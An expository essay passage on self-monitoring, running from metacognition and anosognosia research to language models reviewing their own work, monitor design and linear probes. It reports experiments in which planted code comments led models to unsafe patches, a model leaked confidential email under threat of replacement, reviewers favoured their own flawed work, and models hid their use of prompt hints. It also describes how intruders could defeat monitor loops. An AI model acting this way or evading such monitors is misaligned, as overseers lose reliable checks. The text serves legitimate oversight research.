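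Armstrong and Shoemaker may disagree less than they seem to. Stoljar, in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, points out that Armstrong thought purposeful thinking was impossible without introspection. Someone multiplying two numbers in her head has to know which step she has reached to know what to do next. Barz describes a compromise that Stoljar has explored, in which rationality requires people to be aware of their conscious states but does not guarantee that they will be. This version seems the most useful for thinking about monitors, because it treats self-awareness as something a mind can do well or badly.

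### Three models of confidence

The householder may know exactly what she thinks and still be wrong about the boiler. To catch her mistake, she has to judge whether her thought is likely to be true. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of how people make such judgments.

In a typical experiment, a volunteer watches moving dots and says whether they are drifting left or right. Let *w* be the true direction, with −1 for left and +1 for right. The volunteer's brain receives a noisy signal *D*, which is *w* plus random error, and she answers "right" if *D* is above zero. Her confidence *z* is the probability that her answer *a* is correct, given a signal *C* that she uses to judge it:

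*z* = P(*a* = *w* | *C*, *a*).

The models differ in where *C* comes from.

In the first-order model, confidence uses the same signal as the decision, so *C* = *D*. If the random error follows a bell curve with variance *σ*², and the two directions are equally likely, then

*z* = 1/(1 + e^(−2|*D*|/*σ*²)).

The lowest possible value is 0.5, when *D* is zero. The volunteer can be unsure of her answer but can never conclude that it is probably wrong, because any signal that favoured "left" would already have made her answer "left".

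The postdecisional model adds evidence *N* that arrives after the answer, so *C* = *D* + *N*. Suppose *σ*² is 1 and the dots are drifting left, but *D* is 0.3. The volunteer answers "right" with 65 percent confidence. If *N* is then −1.2, *C* becomes −0.9 and her confidence in "right" falls to 14 percent, which means she has noticed her mistake.

In the second-order model, *C* is a separate signal that is correlated with *D*. The volunteer judges her own answer much as she would judge someone else's. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each direction is proportional to

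P(*C* | *w*) × P(*a* | *C*, *w*).

The first factor is how well the direction explains her confidence signal, and the second is how likely she would have been to give this answer if that were the direction. Her answer is therefore evidence about *D*, which she cannot observe directly.

Suppose that *C* is again −0.9, that both signals have a noise variance of 1, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Based on the confidence signal alone, the probability of "right" would be 14 percent. Once the volunteer takes her answer into account, it rises to about 39 percent. She still thinks she was probably wrong, but allows that the part of her brain that chose the answer may have had better information.

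The correlation, *ρ*, determines how many mistakes she can notice. With this amount of noise, each signal points in the right direction 84 percent of the time. If she answers wrongly, the chance that *C* is wrong too is 16 percent when *ρ* is zero, 39 percent when it is 0.5, and 73 percent when it is 0.9. When *C* is also wrong, it agrees with her answer, so she cannot notice the error. When *ρ* reaches 1, the two signals are the same and the model becomes the first-order one. In a boiler, the covariance between the controller's failures and the checker's similarly determines how many of the controller's failures the checker can catch.

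More surprisingly, a closer link can make self-monitoring worse even when the confidence signal is no noisier than before. Fleming and Daw suggest that some patients may lose insight into their own condition in this way. They acknowledge that an earlier model of confidence in memory predicts the opposite, that a closer link makes confidence a better guide to performance. Experiments could in principle distinguish between the two models.

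People notice their own mistakes, often very quickly, which counts against the first-order model as a complete account. In experiments, people also become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their wrong ones as the task gets easier. All three models predict this well-known pattern, so it does not help to choose between them.

A better test is whether giving an answer affects how well people judge it. Only the second-order model predicts that it does. In one experiment, volunteers said whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Those who rated their confidence after answering were better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated it beforehand. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the same improvement in two further experiments. The model also predicts that people will be less confident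 overall after answering, but this happened in only one of those two experiments.

These results suggest that people use their own answers as evidence. They do not show where the confidence signal is. Fleming and Daw deliberately leave open whether it comes from a parallel pathway, from the same nerve cells at a later moment, or from a noisy copy of the decision signal. A monitor can therefore have partly independent evidence without tissue of its own. It can even outperform the system it monitors if its signal is less noisy.

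Studies of damaged or silenced brain regions provide some evidence that making a decision and judging one's confidence in it depend on partly different tissue. Patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex were worse at judging whether their answers in a visual task were right, although they answered as accurately as other people. In monkeys, temporarily silencing cells in the pulvinar, a deeper region, made the animals decline more of the difficult choices but did not make their decisions worse.

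### Patients who do not know they are paralysed

Some patients paralysed on one side of the body by a stroke insist that nothing is wrong, a condition doctors call anosognosia for hemiplegia. When asked to clap, some move only one hand and say they have clapped. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates of 32 percent very soon after damage to the right side of the brain and 5 percent after six months.

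Some paralysed patients deny that they are paralysed, perhaps because a single injury destroyed both their ability to move and the part of the brain that monitors movement. Berti, Bottini and colleagues found evidence for this idea in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control* (2005). They examined where these patients had brain damage and linked the denial to damage in areas involved in planning movements, especially the premotor cortex. They suggested that the brain may monitor a function within the same network that carries it out.

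Surgeons later tested the idea more directly in twelve patients who were awake during operations to remove brain tumours (Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues, 2020, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*). Each patient kept turning a small handle with the right hand. Eight also kept saying "OK" while the hand was working normally and "STOP" if they noticed a problem. The surgeons then applied a weak current to one of two brain areas.

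Both kinds of stimulation could stop the hand. When the surgeons stimulated the sensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin and muscles, the patients said "STOP" every time. When they stimulated the premotor cortex, the patients kept saying "OK" in eight of the nine trials in which they could speak clearly. The surgeons questioned the remaining four patients just after stimulating the premotor cortex, and all four said they had kept moving.

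This is good evidence that one disturbance can both stop a movement and prevent awareness that it has stopped. The comparison with the sensory cortex shows that stopping the hand does not by itself prevent that awareness. But the experiment included only 13 stimulations of the premotor cortex and 10 of the sensory cortex, and Fornia and colleagues recommend repeating it with more patients.

Studies of strokes suggest that lasting unawareness requires more than damage to one shared area. Pacella and colleagues compared 95 paralysed patients who were unaware of their paralysis with 79 who were aware of it. Unawareness was associated with damage in three networks: one that helps to plan movements, one that deals with emotion and memory, and one that directs attention to important events. Damage to any single network could not fully explain the unawareness. A patient may thus fail to detect that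 her arm is still, to see why it matters, and to update her old belief that she can walk.

Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, also found a difference in the connections between distant regions, but no single region that was more damaged in 28 unaware patients than in 35 aware ones. The negative result is weak because they had to trace many of the injuries by hand from pictures in older publications, which often showed only a few slices of the brain. Earlier findings about the location also conflict. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* contrasts the premotor findings with work that emphasises the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain.

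Several patients who are unaware of their paralysis seem to have one working monitor and one faulty one. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, five of twelve such patients behaved in ways that conflicted with what they said about their paralysis. Such a patient might grip a bottle between her legs to open it with one hand while claiming that both hands are fine. Three became more aware of their paralysis when they tried to act. The system that guides a patient's behaviour may have information that the system behind her spoken reports lacks.

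*The neurological implications of metacognition* reaches the opposite conclusion to Berti and colleagues. It treats the condition as a sign that self-monitoring works independently of the systems for action, because patients can still plan movements but do not know that they are paralysed. This shows that awareness can fail while planning survives, but showing that the two fail independently would require knowing how often each fails with and without the other.

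The evidence fits a common cause better than a single shared part. In both groups that Monai and colleagues studied, the injuries lay mainly in the region supplied by one large artery. A blockage in that artery could damage a movement pathway and several awareness networks at once, even if they shared no nerve cells. The blood supply would then have the same role as the power supply on the boiler's chip. Whether a patient remains aware of her paralysis could depend on how far the damage spreads.

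The condition also involves a problem with evidence. According to one influential theory, people are usually aware of the movement they intended, and the brain detects any failure by comparing that movement with signals from the body. If this comparison breaks down, the patient reports the intended movement as though it had happened. The alarm on Dennett's ship failed in a similar way when it relied on the motor that was supposed to turn the rudder to determine the rudder's position.

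Outside evidence can sometimes help. *Another perspective on anosognosia* describes a patient with severe unawareness of her paralysis who regained lasting awareness after watching herself on video. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, note that some patients recognise the paralysis when asked to take another person's point of view. But many still deny it after repeated demonstrations, so better evidence does not help a patient who cannot use it to revise her beliefs.

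Most of this research concerns the right side of the brain, partly because damage to the left often affects speech and makes patients hard to interview. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) found estimates that between 3.6 and 50 percent of patients with damage on the left are unaware of their motor deficits. The range is probably due more to differences between the tests than to differences between the patients. In one study, a spoken interview identified unawareness in 10 percent of patients, while a test using drawings raised the figure to 40 percent.

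### Dennett's termites and Ismael's ship

A patient who describes a movement that never happened seems to support Dennett's view that the self in a person's account of her own actions is a useful fiction. With the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, he compared the brain to a termite colony. The colony builds elaborate mounds and sends out raiding parties, but no termite has a plan for the whole. Each does its own job and responds to its neighbours. Dennett thought the brain likewise had no central supervisor.

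Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, agrees that there is no little person in the brain but denies that this rules out central control. She describes a ship whose crew take sightings and instrument readings. A computer uses these to plot the ship's position on a map, compares it with the destination, and issues an order such as "head due north". The crew carry out the order without understanding it. Nobody on board needs to know where the ship is, because the computer steers using a map that combines the crew's information.

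A termite colony has nothing like this map. Each termite responds directly to its own information, so the colony cannot combine everything its members know before choosing a course. Ismael argues that Dennett's theory places the human brain awkwardly between the two. On this account, the brain has the equipment to build a map and reason about it, but the result goes into stories for other people and never guides behaviour. Evolution would be unlikely to maintain equipment that takes so many resources if it did nothing useful.

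Ismael shows convincingly that central control does not require an inner captain. Her example of a ship does not prove that human brains work this way, and she admits that Dennett sometimes gives the inner story a much larger role. The ship is also a fallible monitor, because its map is only as accurate as the sightings. If the crew reported the course they had ordered instead of the one they were on, the ship would behave like a patient with anosognosia.

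She also compares a person's inner voice to a court's spokesperson, who helps to make a decision the court's own by announcing it on the judges' behalf. A person's inner voice may similarly help to make up her mind. A monitor's report cannot work this way, because a report that made itself true could never reveal a fault.

In normal use, the map shows the ship and the surrounding water but not what the crew are doing. Ismael says in a note that the map would also need to show the crew's activity if things broke down. Researchers in artificial intelligence have designed systems that monitor their own internal activity.

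### A brain that watches another brain

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts only on what happens inside the A-brain.

The B-brain can be useful without understanding what the A-brain is trying to do. If the A-brain keeps repeating the same steps, for instance, the B-brain can interrupt it and make it try something else. Minsky compared the B-brain to a management consultant, who can spot a bad strategy without knowing every detail of the client's business. This lack of understanding also leads to mistakes. An A-brain adding up a long column of numbers needs to repeat the same steps, but the B-brain may mistake the repetition for a loop and interrupt. Minsky thought this might be why people get bored with such tasks.

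A B-brain can easily detect disorder in an A-brain's processing but is poorly placed to detect its errors. Suppose an A-brain runs the boiler using the thermometer on the rusty pipe, which reads too low. It compares each reading with its setting and keeps the burner on while the water overheats. The B-brain can observe this orderly process in detail, but it has no independent evidence of the water's temperature.

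The philosopher Aaron Sloman, at the University of Birmingham, included a similar monitor in a design with three layers. A reactive layer responds directly to events, as when a person pulls her hand away from a hot pipe. A deliberative layer compares the likely results of possible actions. The top layer monitors, evaluates and redirects the system's own thinking. Sloman's student Luc Beaudoin had named this meta-management.

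In Sloman's design, the layers run at the same time and can interrupt one another, so the top layer is not always in control. He used this to explain some features of grief. A bereaved person may decide to concentrate on her work, notice that her thoughts have gone back to the friend who died, and try again but fail again. Her meta-management still observes her thoughts correctly but has lost much of its control over them. The lower layers can take over her attention through the same connections that meta-management uses to redirect them.

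A meta-management layer can have its own standards, which the B-brain in Minsky's simplest examples hardly needs. It might evaluate a train of thought by whether the thinking is making progress, or by a rule the person learned from others. But it gets much of its information from the processes it evaluates, and it can be damaged or mistaken like any other part of the system. A designer who relies on it therefore has to consider what would happen if it failed.

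### Who monitors the monitor

The obvious precaution is to add another monitor to watch the first. Minsky suggested that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on, and Armstrong allowed that one scanner could scan another. Closer to Truth's *Armstrong’s Higher-Order Perception Theory* explains that this does not commit him to an infinite series, because the series can end with a scanner that nothing scans. That is acceptable in a theory of awareness, since people are not aware of everything in their minds, but less acceptable in a security system, where an intruder can attack the last monitor and nothing will report it.

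Catriona Kennedy, who worked with Sloman at Birmingham, arranged monitors in a closed loop instead of a tower. She wanted a program to recover without human help after an intruder had changed its code, including the code it used to monitor itself. In "Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion Using Distributed Reflection" (2003), she and Sloman describe agents, which are parts of a program that can act on their own, observing and protecting one another. The method works roughly as follows:

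1. During a training period with no intruder present, each agent records which rules another agent runs, including the rules for monitoring. It uses the record to build a model of that agent's normal activity.
2. Once the system is in use, the agent compares new records with its model.
3. If a familiar rule stops running or an unfamiliar one starts, the agent treats this as a possible fault.
4. It suppresses the suspicious activity and restores the original rules from a stored copy.

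If the boiler's controller and checker monitor each other in this way and an intruder deletes the checker's monitoring rules, the checker cannot report the loss, because the missing rules are the ones that would have detected it. Kennedy called this kind of limitation reflective blindness. But the controller has learned that those rules normally run in every cycle, so it detects that they have disappeared from the checker's record and restores them.

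The loop avoids an infinite regress by using a finite number of monitors, each watched by another. No agent has to observe itself or hold a complete model of the system, so the design avoids the limits on self-measurement that apply to any single part. In tests in a simple virtual world, the system recovered from certain attacks that caused it to make wrong decisions, even when the intruder had also disabled some of its monitoring.

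This is a practical answer, but it does not settle the question of trust. The checker's reliability depends on the controller, whose reliability depends on the checker. The loop can repair a broken part only while another part still works, so an intruder who deletes both sets of monitoring rules before either agent takes its next turn will defeat it, and a voltage dip could do the same.

Mutual repair also requires giving up isolation. The controller can restore the checker's rules only if it has permission to rewrite them. An intruder who takes over the controller can use that permission to "repair" a healthy checker by removing its 200 °F limit. The checker may detect that the controller has changed and try to repair it. Each agent then treats the other as faulty, and with only two of them there is no majority to decide which is right.

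Kennedy extended the design to three agents, so that two can outvote the third if they agree it is faulty. This handles one hostile agent, but the vote fails if the intruder takes over two agents or if, as with Knight and Leveson's programs, most of the voters make the same mistake.

Training creates other difficulties. An agent repairing another runs rules it rarely uses, so an observer that has seen only quiet periods may mistake the repair for an attack. Staging some faults during training can teach the agents what a repair looks like, though nobody can stage every fault. A more basic problem is that the agents learn what is normal from the system they are supposed to check. If the controller's original rules let the water get too hot, the checker will learn to treat those rules as normal and restore them if anyone corrects the error.

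Kennedy and Sloman partly dealt with this by including components that monitor the quality of the results. In the boiler, such a component would check the water temperature as well as the list of rules. If it had its own thermometer, it could detect that a normal program was doing its job badly.

Their agents all ran inside one simulation program, which gave each its turn and supplied the records they used to observe one another. An intruder who controlled that program could have stopped every agent at once, or shown each a false record of the others working normally.

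## Language models that review their own work

Kennedy's agents ran inside one program, but each had its own rules and kept its own record of the others. A language model that reviews its own work has less separation, because the same weights produce both the work and the review. Apart from its weights, the model has only the conversation text to work from, which marks who wrote each turn.

Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a fault in the boiler's control program, and the model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The engineer can ask for a review in any of these ways:

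- In the same conversation. The engineer asks the model, as a follow-up question, whether its patch is correct. The reviewer has the author's weights and everything the author read and wrote.
- In a fresh conversation. The engineer pastes the patch into a new conversation with the same model. The weights are the same, but the patch now arrives as part of the user's message.
- From a different model. The engineer pastes the patch into another company's model. Its weights are different, although its makers may have trained it on much of the same text.

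When a language model reviews its work in a new conversation instead of the original one, its context changes but its weights don't, so an experiment can separate the effects of the two.

### One action, two conversations

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions on a scale of about ten points, and varied how the prompt presented each action. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as something the model had written earlier, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

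They used four main datasets of coding and computer tasks:

- Code correctness. The models wrote patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, and rated how likely each patch was to be right. Running the software's own tests then showed which patches worked.
- Code risk. The researchers planted comments in the code that looked like notes from its maintainers and encouraged unsafe changes. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the planted advice, then asked how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.
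- Computer use. In 200 written situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, the models rated the risk of actions that they had not produced themselves.
- Office email. A model handled a company's email under threat of replacement, and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

For the first dataset, Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Their measure, AUROC, is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half:

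AUROC = P(*r*₊ > *r*₋) + ½ P(*r*₊ = *r*₋).

Here *r*₊ is the rating of a working patch and *r*₋ that of a failing one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random ratings give 0.5. Suppose two working patches get 9 and 6, and two failing ones get 7 and 3. The working patch has the higher rating in three of the four working-failing pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the reviewer adds two points to every rating, the AUROC stays at 0.75. If it adds two points only to the failing patches, one pair becomes a tie and the AUROC falls to about 0.63.

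When the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, its ratings distinguished working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Given one working patch and one failing patch, the model therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh conversation and about 11% of the time in the same turn. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones.

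The other datasets had no such objective test, but the ratings mostly moved in the same direction. In one of the code-risk comparisons, the reviewer was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 in the original one. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Every model showed the bias in at least one setting, but not all showed it in every setting.

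In a fresh conversation, a model's average rating of an unsafe patch typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. Ratings shifted much more when the patch's place in the conversation implied who had written it. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on the bias.

### Why ordinary tests can miss the bias

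Developers often test a monitor on a stored set of examples, but Khullar and colleagues found that this can make a self-reviewing model look better than it is. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the prompt presented the patches as Sonnet's own. This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because Sonnet and GPT-5 are different reviewers. But when the researchers paired many author models with many reviewer models, the bias was concentrated in cases where a model reviewed its own work.

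The developer in this example would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh conversation, and might then accept every patch rated 7 or above. In real use, this threshold would let through more faulty patches than the test had predicted.

The models seem to respond to something in their own work besides its position in the conversation, but *Self-Attribution Bias* does not identify what. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one possibility, reporting that some models can sometimes distinguish their own earlier output from text that a researcher has inserted in their name. A model might also find its own style familiar. Neither explanation covers the 200 computer-use situations, where the ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions.

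The experiments used short, simple conversations. A coding agent may work for hours, and its software may replace earlier turns with summaries, which could weaken or strengthen the bias. The researchers also had few examples of a model doing something seriously harmful without heavy prompting.

Within these limits, the result shows that sharing context can make a reviewer less accurate in a way that sharing weights alone does not. The same model sorted patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation but did noticeably worse in the original one. Starting a fresh conversation therefore gives the reviewer some evidential independence without changing its substrate.

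Khullar and colleagues point out that a developer can keep the task visible to the reviewer by copying the whole transcript into the new conversation as material to judge. This takes more computation, because the computer can no longer reuse the calculations it stored while writing the patch. The transcript also includes whatever misled the model that wrote the patch. If a planted comment in the boiler's code gives the safe limit as 220 °F, a reviewer that reads the same comment may accept that limit too.

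### What the weights carry into a fresh conversation

A model can still favor its own work when reviewing it in a fresh conversation. Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own output above comparable output from others, even when nothing in the prompt reveals the author. It differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same action differently depending on how it is presented.

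A model might rank its own answers highly because they are in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how several research groups have tried to separate this from bias, for instance by using tasks with verifiable answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether an answer met each of a list of specific requirements. A program could check every requirement, so the researchers knew which ones an answer had failed. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly mark a failed requirement as met when the answer was their own. Using several judges together reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

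A model's preference for its own answers is harder to interpret when no program can check them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions without being told who had written them. They placed their own answers about 1.2 positions higher on average, with or without a list of criteria. Judges also ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. That figure includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how far the preference extends to other models in the family.

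Khullar and colleagues cite familiarity as one explanation for why language models favor their own work. A language model tends to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to it. Its own output is predictable because the same weights chose the words, and this remains true in a fresh conversation.

These findings are compatible with the AUROC of 0.99, which measures how well the reviewer ranks a model's patches against one another. Being equally lenient towards all of them would not change that ranking. The leniency would matter if the engineer had to choose between the model's patch and a competitor's, or if the reviewer approved every patch above a fixed score.

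### Measuring whether two models err alike

Using a different model avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this similarity, which they call CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only the agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce:

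*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the probability that the two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question. If model 1 gives option *o* a probability of *p*₁(*o*) and model 2 gives it *p*₂(*o*), then

*c*_obs = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*),

where the sum runs over the options. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what two independent models would reach. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let *n* be the number of options. Then

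*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong, assuming that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options.

Suppose two models each answer eight of ten questions correctly, with four options per question and full confidence in every answer. Then *c*_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they miss the same two questions and choose the same wrong options, they agree on all ten and *κ* is 1. If they share one mistake and each makes one other mistake alone, they agree on eight and *κ* is about 0.42. If they miss entirely different questions, they agree on six and *κ* is about −0.15, less agreement than independent models would show.

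Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to thousands of difficult questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains part of this, because a capable judge tends to resemble other capable models and rightly gives them high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 percent of those from a Llama model that scored higher when graded against an answer key.

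*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way this can happen. A model judging without an answer key accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. It therefore tends to overrate models weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones. In the boiler example, a reviewer that also treats the sensor's readings as Celsius will approve a patch with this mistake and may object to a correct one.

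### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models at different levels of ability, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in two sets of answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71, even between models with different makers and designs. In the set from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

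If the trend is real, a developer who replaces both the author and the reviewer with better models will see fewer mistakes, but the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them. Research from 2026 has made the trend less certain.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kinds of data used in both earlier studies, one of which Garg co-wrote. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Eckhardt and Lee had made the same point about separately written programs.

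Differences in question difficulty could even produce the trend. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on hard ones. Two strong models would then agree more often than their accuracy predicts, even if their errors on each question were independent. Goel and colleagues considered difficulty but found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they thought it was not an important cause.

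Jo and colleagues do not conclude that models are independent. They count a question as hard if many models get it wrong, so a mistake common to all the models looks like the result of a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated. The similarity became visible only after they added models from other companies, which disagreed with OpenAI's often enough. In a more varied collection of 451 models, most with open weights, they found clusters that followed developers and model families more closely than accuracy or subject. Some of that similarity probably comes from shared origins.

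In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard each question was from other models' results, then looked for pairs of models that failed together more often than that difficulty predicted. They gave most weight to joint failures on easy questions, which are less likely to happen by chance. Among 18 models, they found significant links between several from rival companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models acting as judges were also more likely to approve wrong answers from models they were more strongly linked to, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

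Measuring these links had little practical benefit. When three judges voted on whether answers were right, a simple majority was correct 84.7 percent of the time. Giving less weight to judges with strong links raised this to 88.2 percent, but weighting judges by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1 percent.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) criticise CAPA for counting agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. In the ten-question example, *κ* is also 0.42 if the models miss the same two questions but choose different wrong options. A reviewer would object to both of the author's mistakes in that case, although possibly for bad reasons. Tieman and Markou instead measure how often both models give the same wrong answer, among the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. This gives zero for the pair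 with different wrong options and one in three for the pair that shared one mistake.

In one study of 38 models and ten sets of questions, the models shared more wrong answers than chance would explain. The estimate of chance allows for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so differences in difficulty between questions may still account for part of the excess. Models whose ordinary writing had less structure in common also shared fewer mistakes. This could help an engineer choose a reviewer without access to the models' weights, though nobody has yet shown that a reviewer chosen this way catches more errors.

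Forecasting is a less clean test because the answers are not yet known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on other questions usually found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 for people. A surprising event would mislead every forecaster in the same direction, so the models' correlation partly reflects how surprising the events were.

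There is good evidence that models from different companies share mistakes, though the amount of sharing depends heavily on the baseline. It is less certain that sharing increases with ability. Jo and colleagues studied the amount of excess agreement, not whether it grows with ability, and Tieman and Markou held ability constant. The links that Kuai and colleagues found among leading models are consistent with such an increase but do not establish it.

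If two models both miss a fault in the engineer's boiler program, the water will overheat whether they missed it because of common training or because the fault is subtle. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A less similar model may help if the cause is common training, but if the fault is hard to see by reading code, a better remedy is a different kind of evidence, such as running the patched program against a simulated boiler.

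### What a model can report about itself

One advantage of self-review is that the conversation already contains the engineer's instructions, the relevant files and the reasons for each change, which an outside reviewer would have to receive or reconstruct. Another is that a follow-up question takes little compute, because it reuses stored calculations.

A model that monitors itself would have a further advantage if it had privileged access, meaning that it could learn something about its own states that an observer with the same record of its behaviour could not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

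Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), the models predicted their own behaviour better than that of other models. Song and colleagues asked models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. But a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

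*Emergent Introspective Awareness* tests whether a model can detect changes to its own activations. The researchers first find the pattern of activations that represents a known concept. They then add this pattern while the model is doing something else and ask whether it notices anything. Because they chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be. Some models detected and named the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. However, the ability was highly unreliable and varied with the context and the model's training.

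This is stronger evidence of access than a fluent explanation would be, because a model can give a plausible account of its reasons without having access to them. In experiments the review describes, researchers put hints to the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. So an engineer who asks why the model changed a limit in the boiler's code may get a sensible reason that played no part in the change.

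Developers can also train models to report their own faults. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises several attempts. OpenAI researchers trained models to add a separate "confession" after the main answer, and rewarded the confession for honesty alone so that admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Researchers using another method, self-report fine-tuning, taught models to admit factual mistakes in their answers to simple questions. In later tests, the models also admitted to hidden objectives they had not been trained to disclose.

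A model confesses in the same conversation in which it did the work, and this arrangement produced self-attribution bias. The results don't conflict, because Khullar and colleagues tested models that hadn't been trained to confess. Rewarding honesty separately gives the monitor its own standard but no new evidence, so a model that wrongly believes the boiler's sensor reports Celsius would be unaware of any error to confess.

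Training a model to confess also changes the weights it uses for ordinary work, so it could make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reviewer in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can switch on or off. The adapter is off while the main model works and on during the review, so training the reviewer cannot change how the main model behaves. However, because the adapter works by adjusting the main model's calculations, retraining the main model may change the reviewer even if the adapter stays the same.

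## Monitors that read a model's internal representations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a model has computed for a piece of text. For example, it might estimate whether a user is asking for something harmful. Unlike the adapter in *Split Personality Training*, it doesn't change the model's calculations. A probe needs very little compute because the model does nearly all the computation, but this also means that all of the probe's input comes from the model.

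### From activations to an alarm

A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In the base models that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied, each list contained between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A probe usually reads a single layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, works like this:

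1. The model processes the text, and the probe takes the activations at the chosen layer.
2. It averages them over the tokens, or over the last few, to get a single list of numbers, *x*.
3. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, *b*. The score is *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.
4. A logistic function turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).
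5. If *p* is above a threshold *τ*, the probe raises an alarm.

Suppose a model that answers questions about boilers has a layer with only two activations. A probe on that layer, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, is meant to detect attempts to disable safety devices. A question about how to bypass the high-limit switch produces the activations (2, 1), so the score is 2×2 − 1 − 1 = 2 and *p* is 0.88. A question about how to test the switch produces (1, 2), so the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and *p* is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe flags only the first question.

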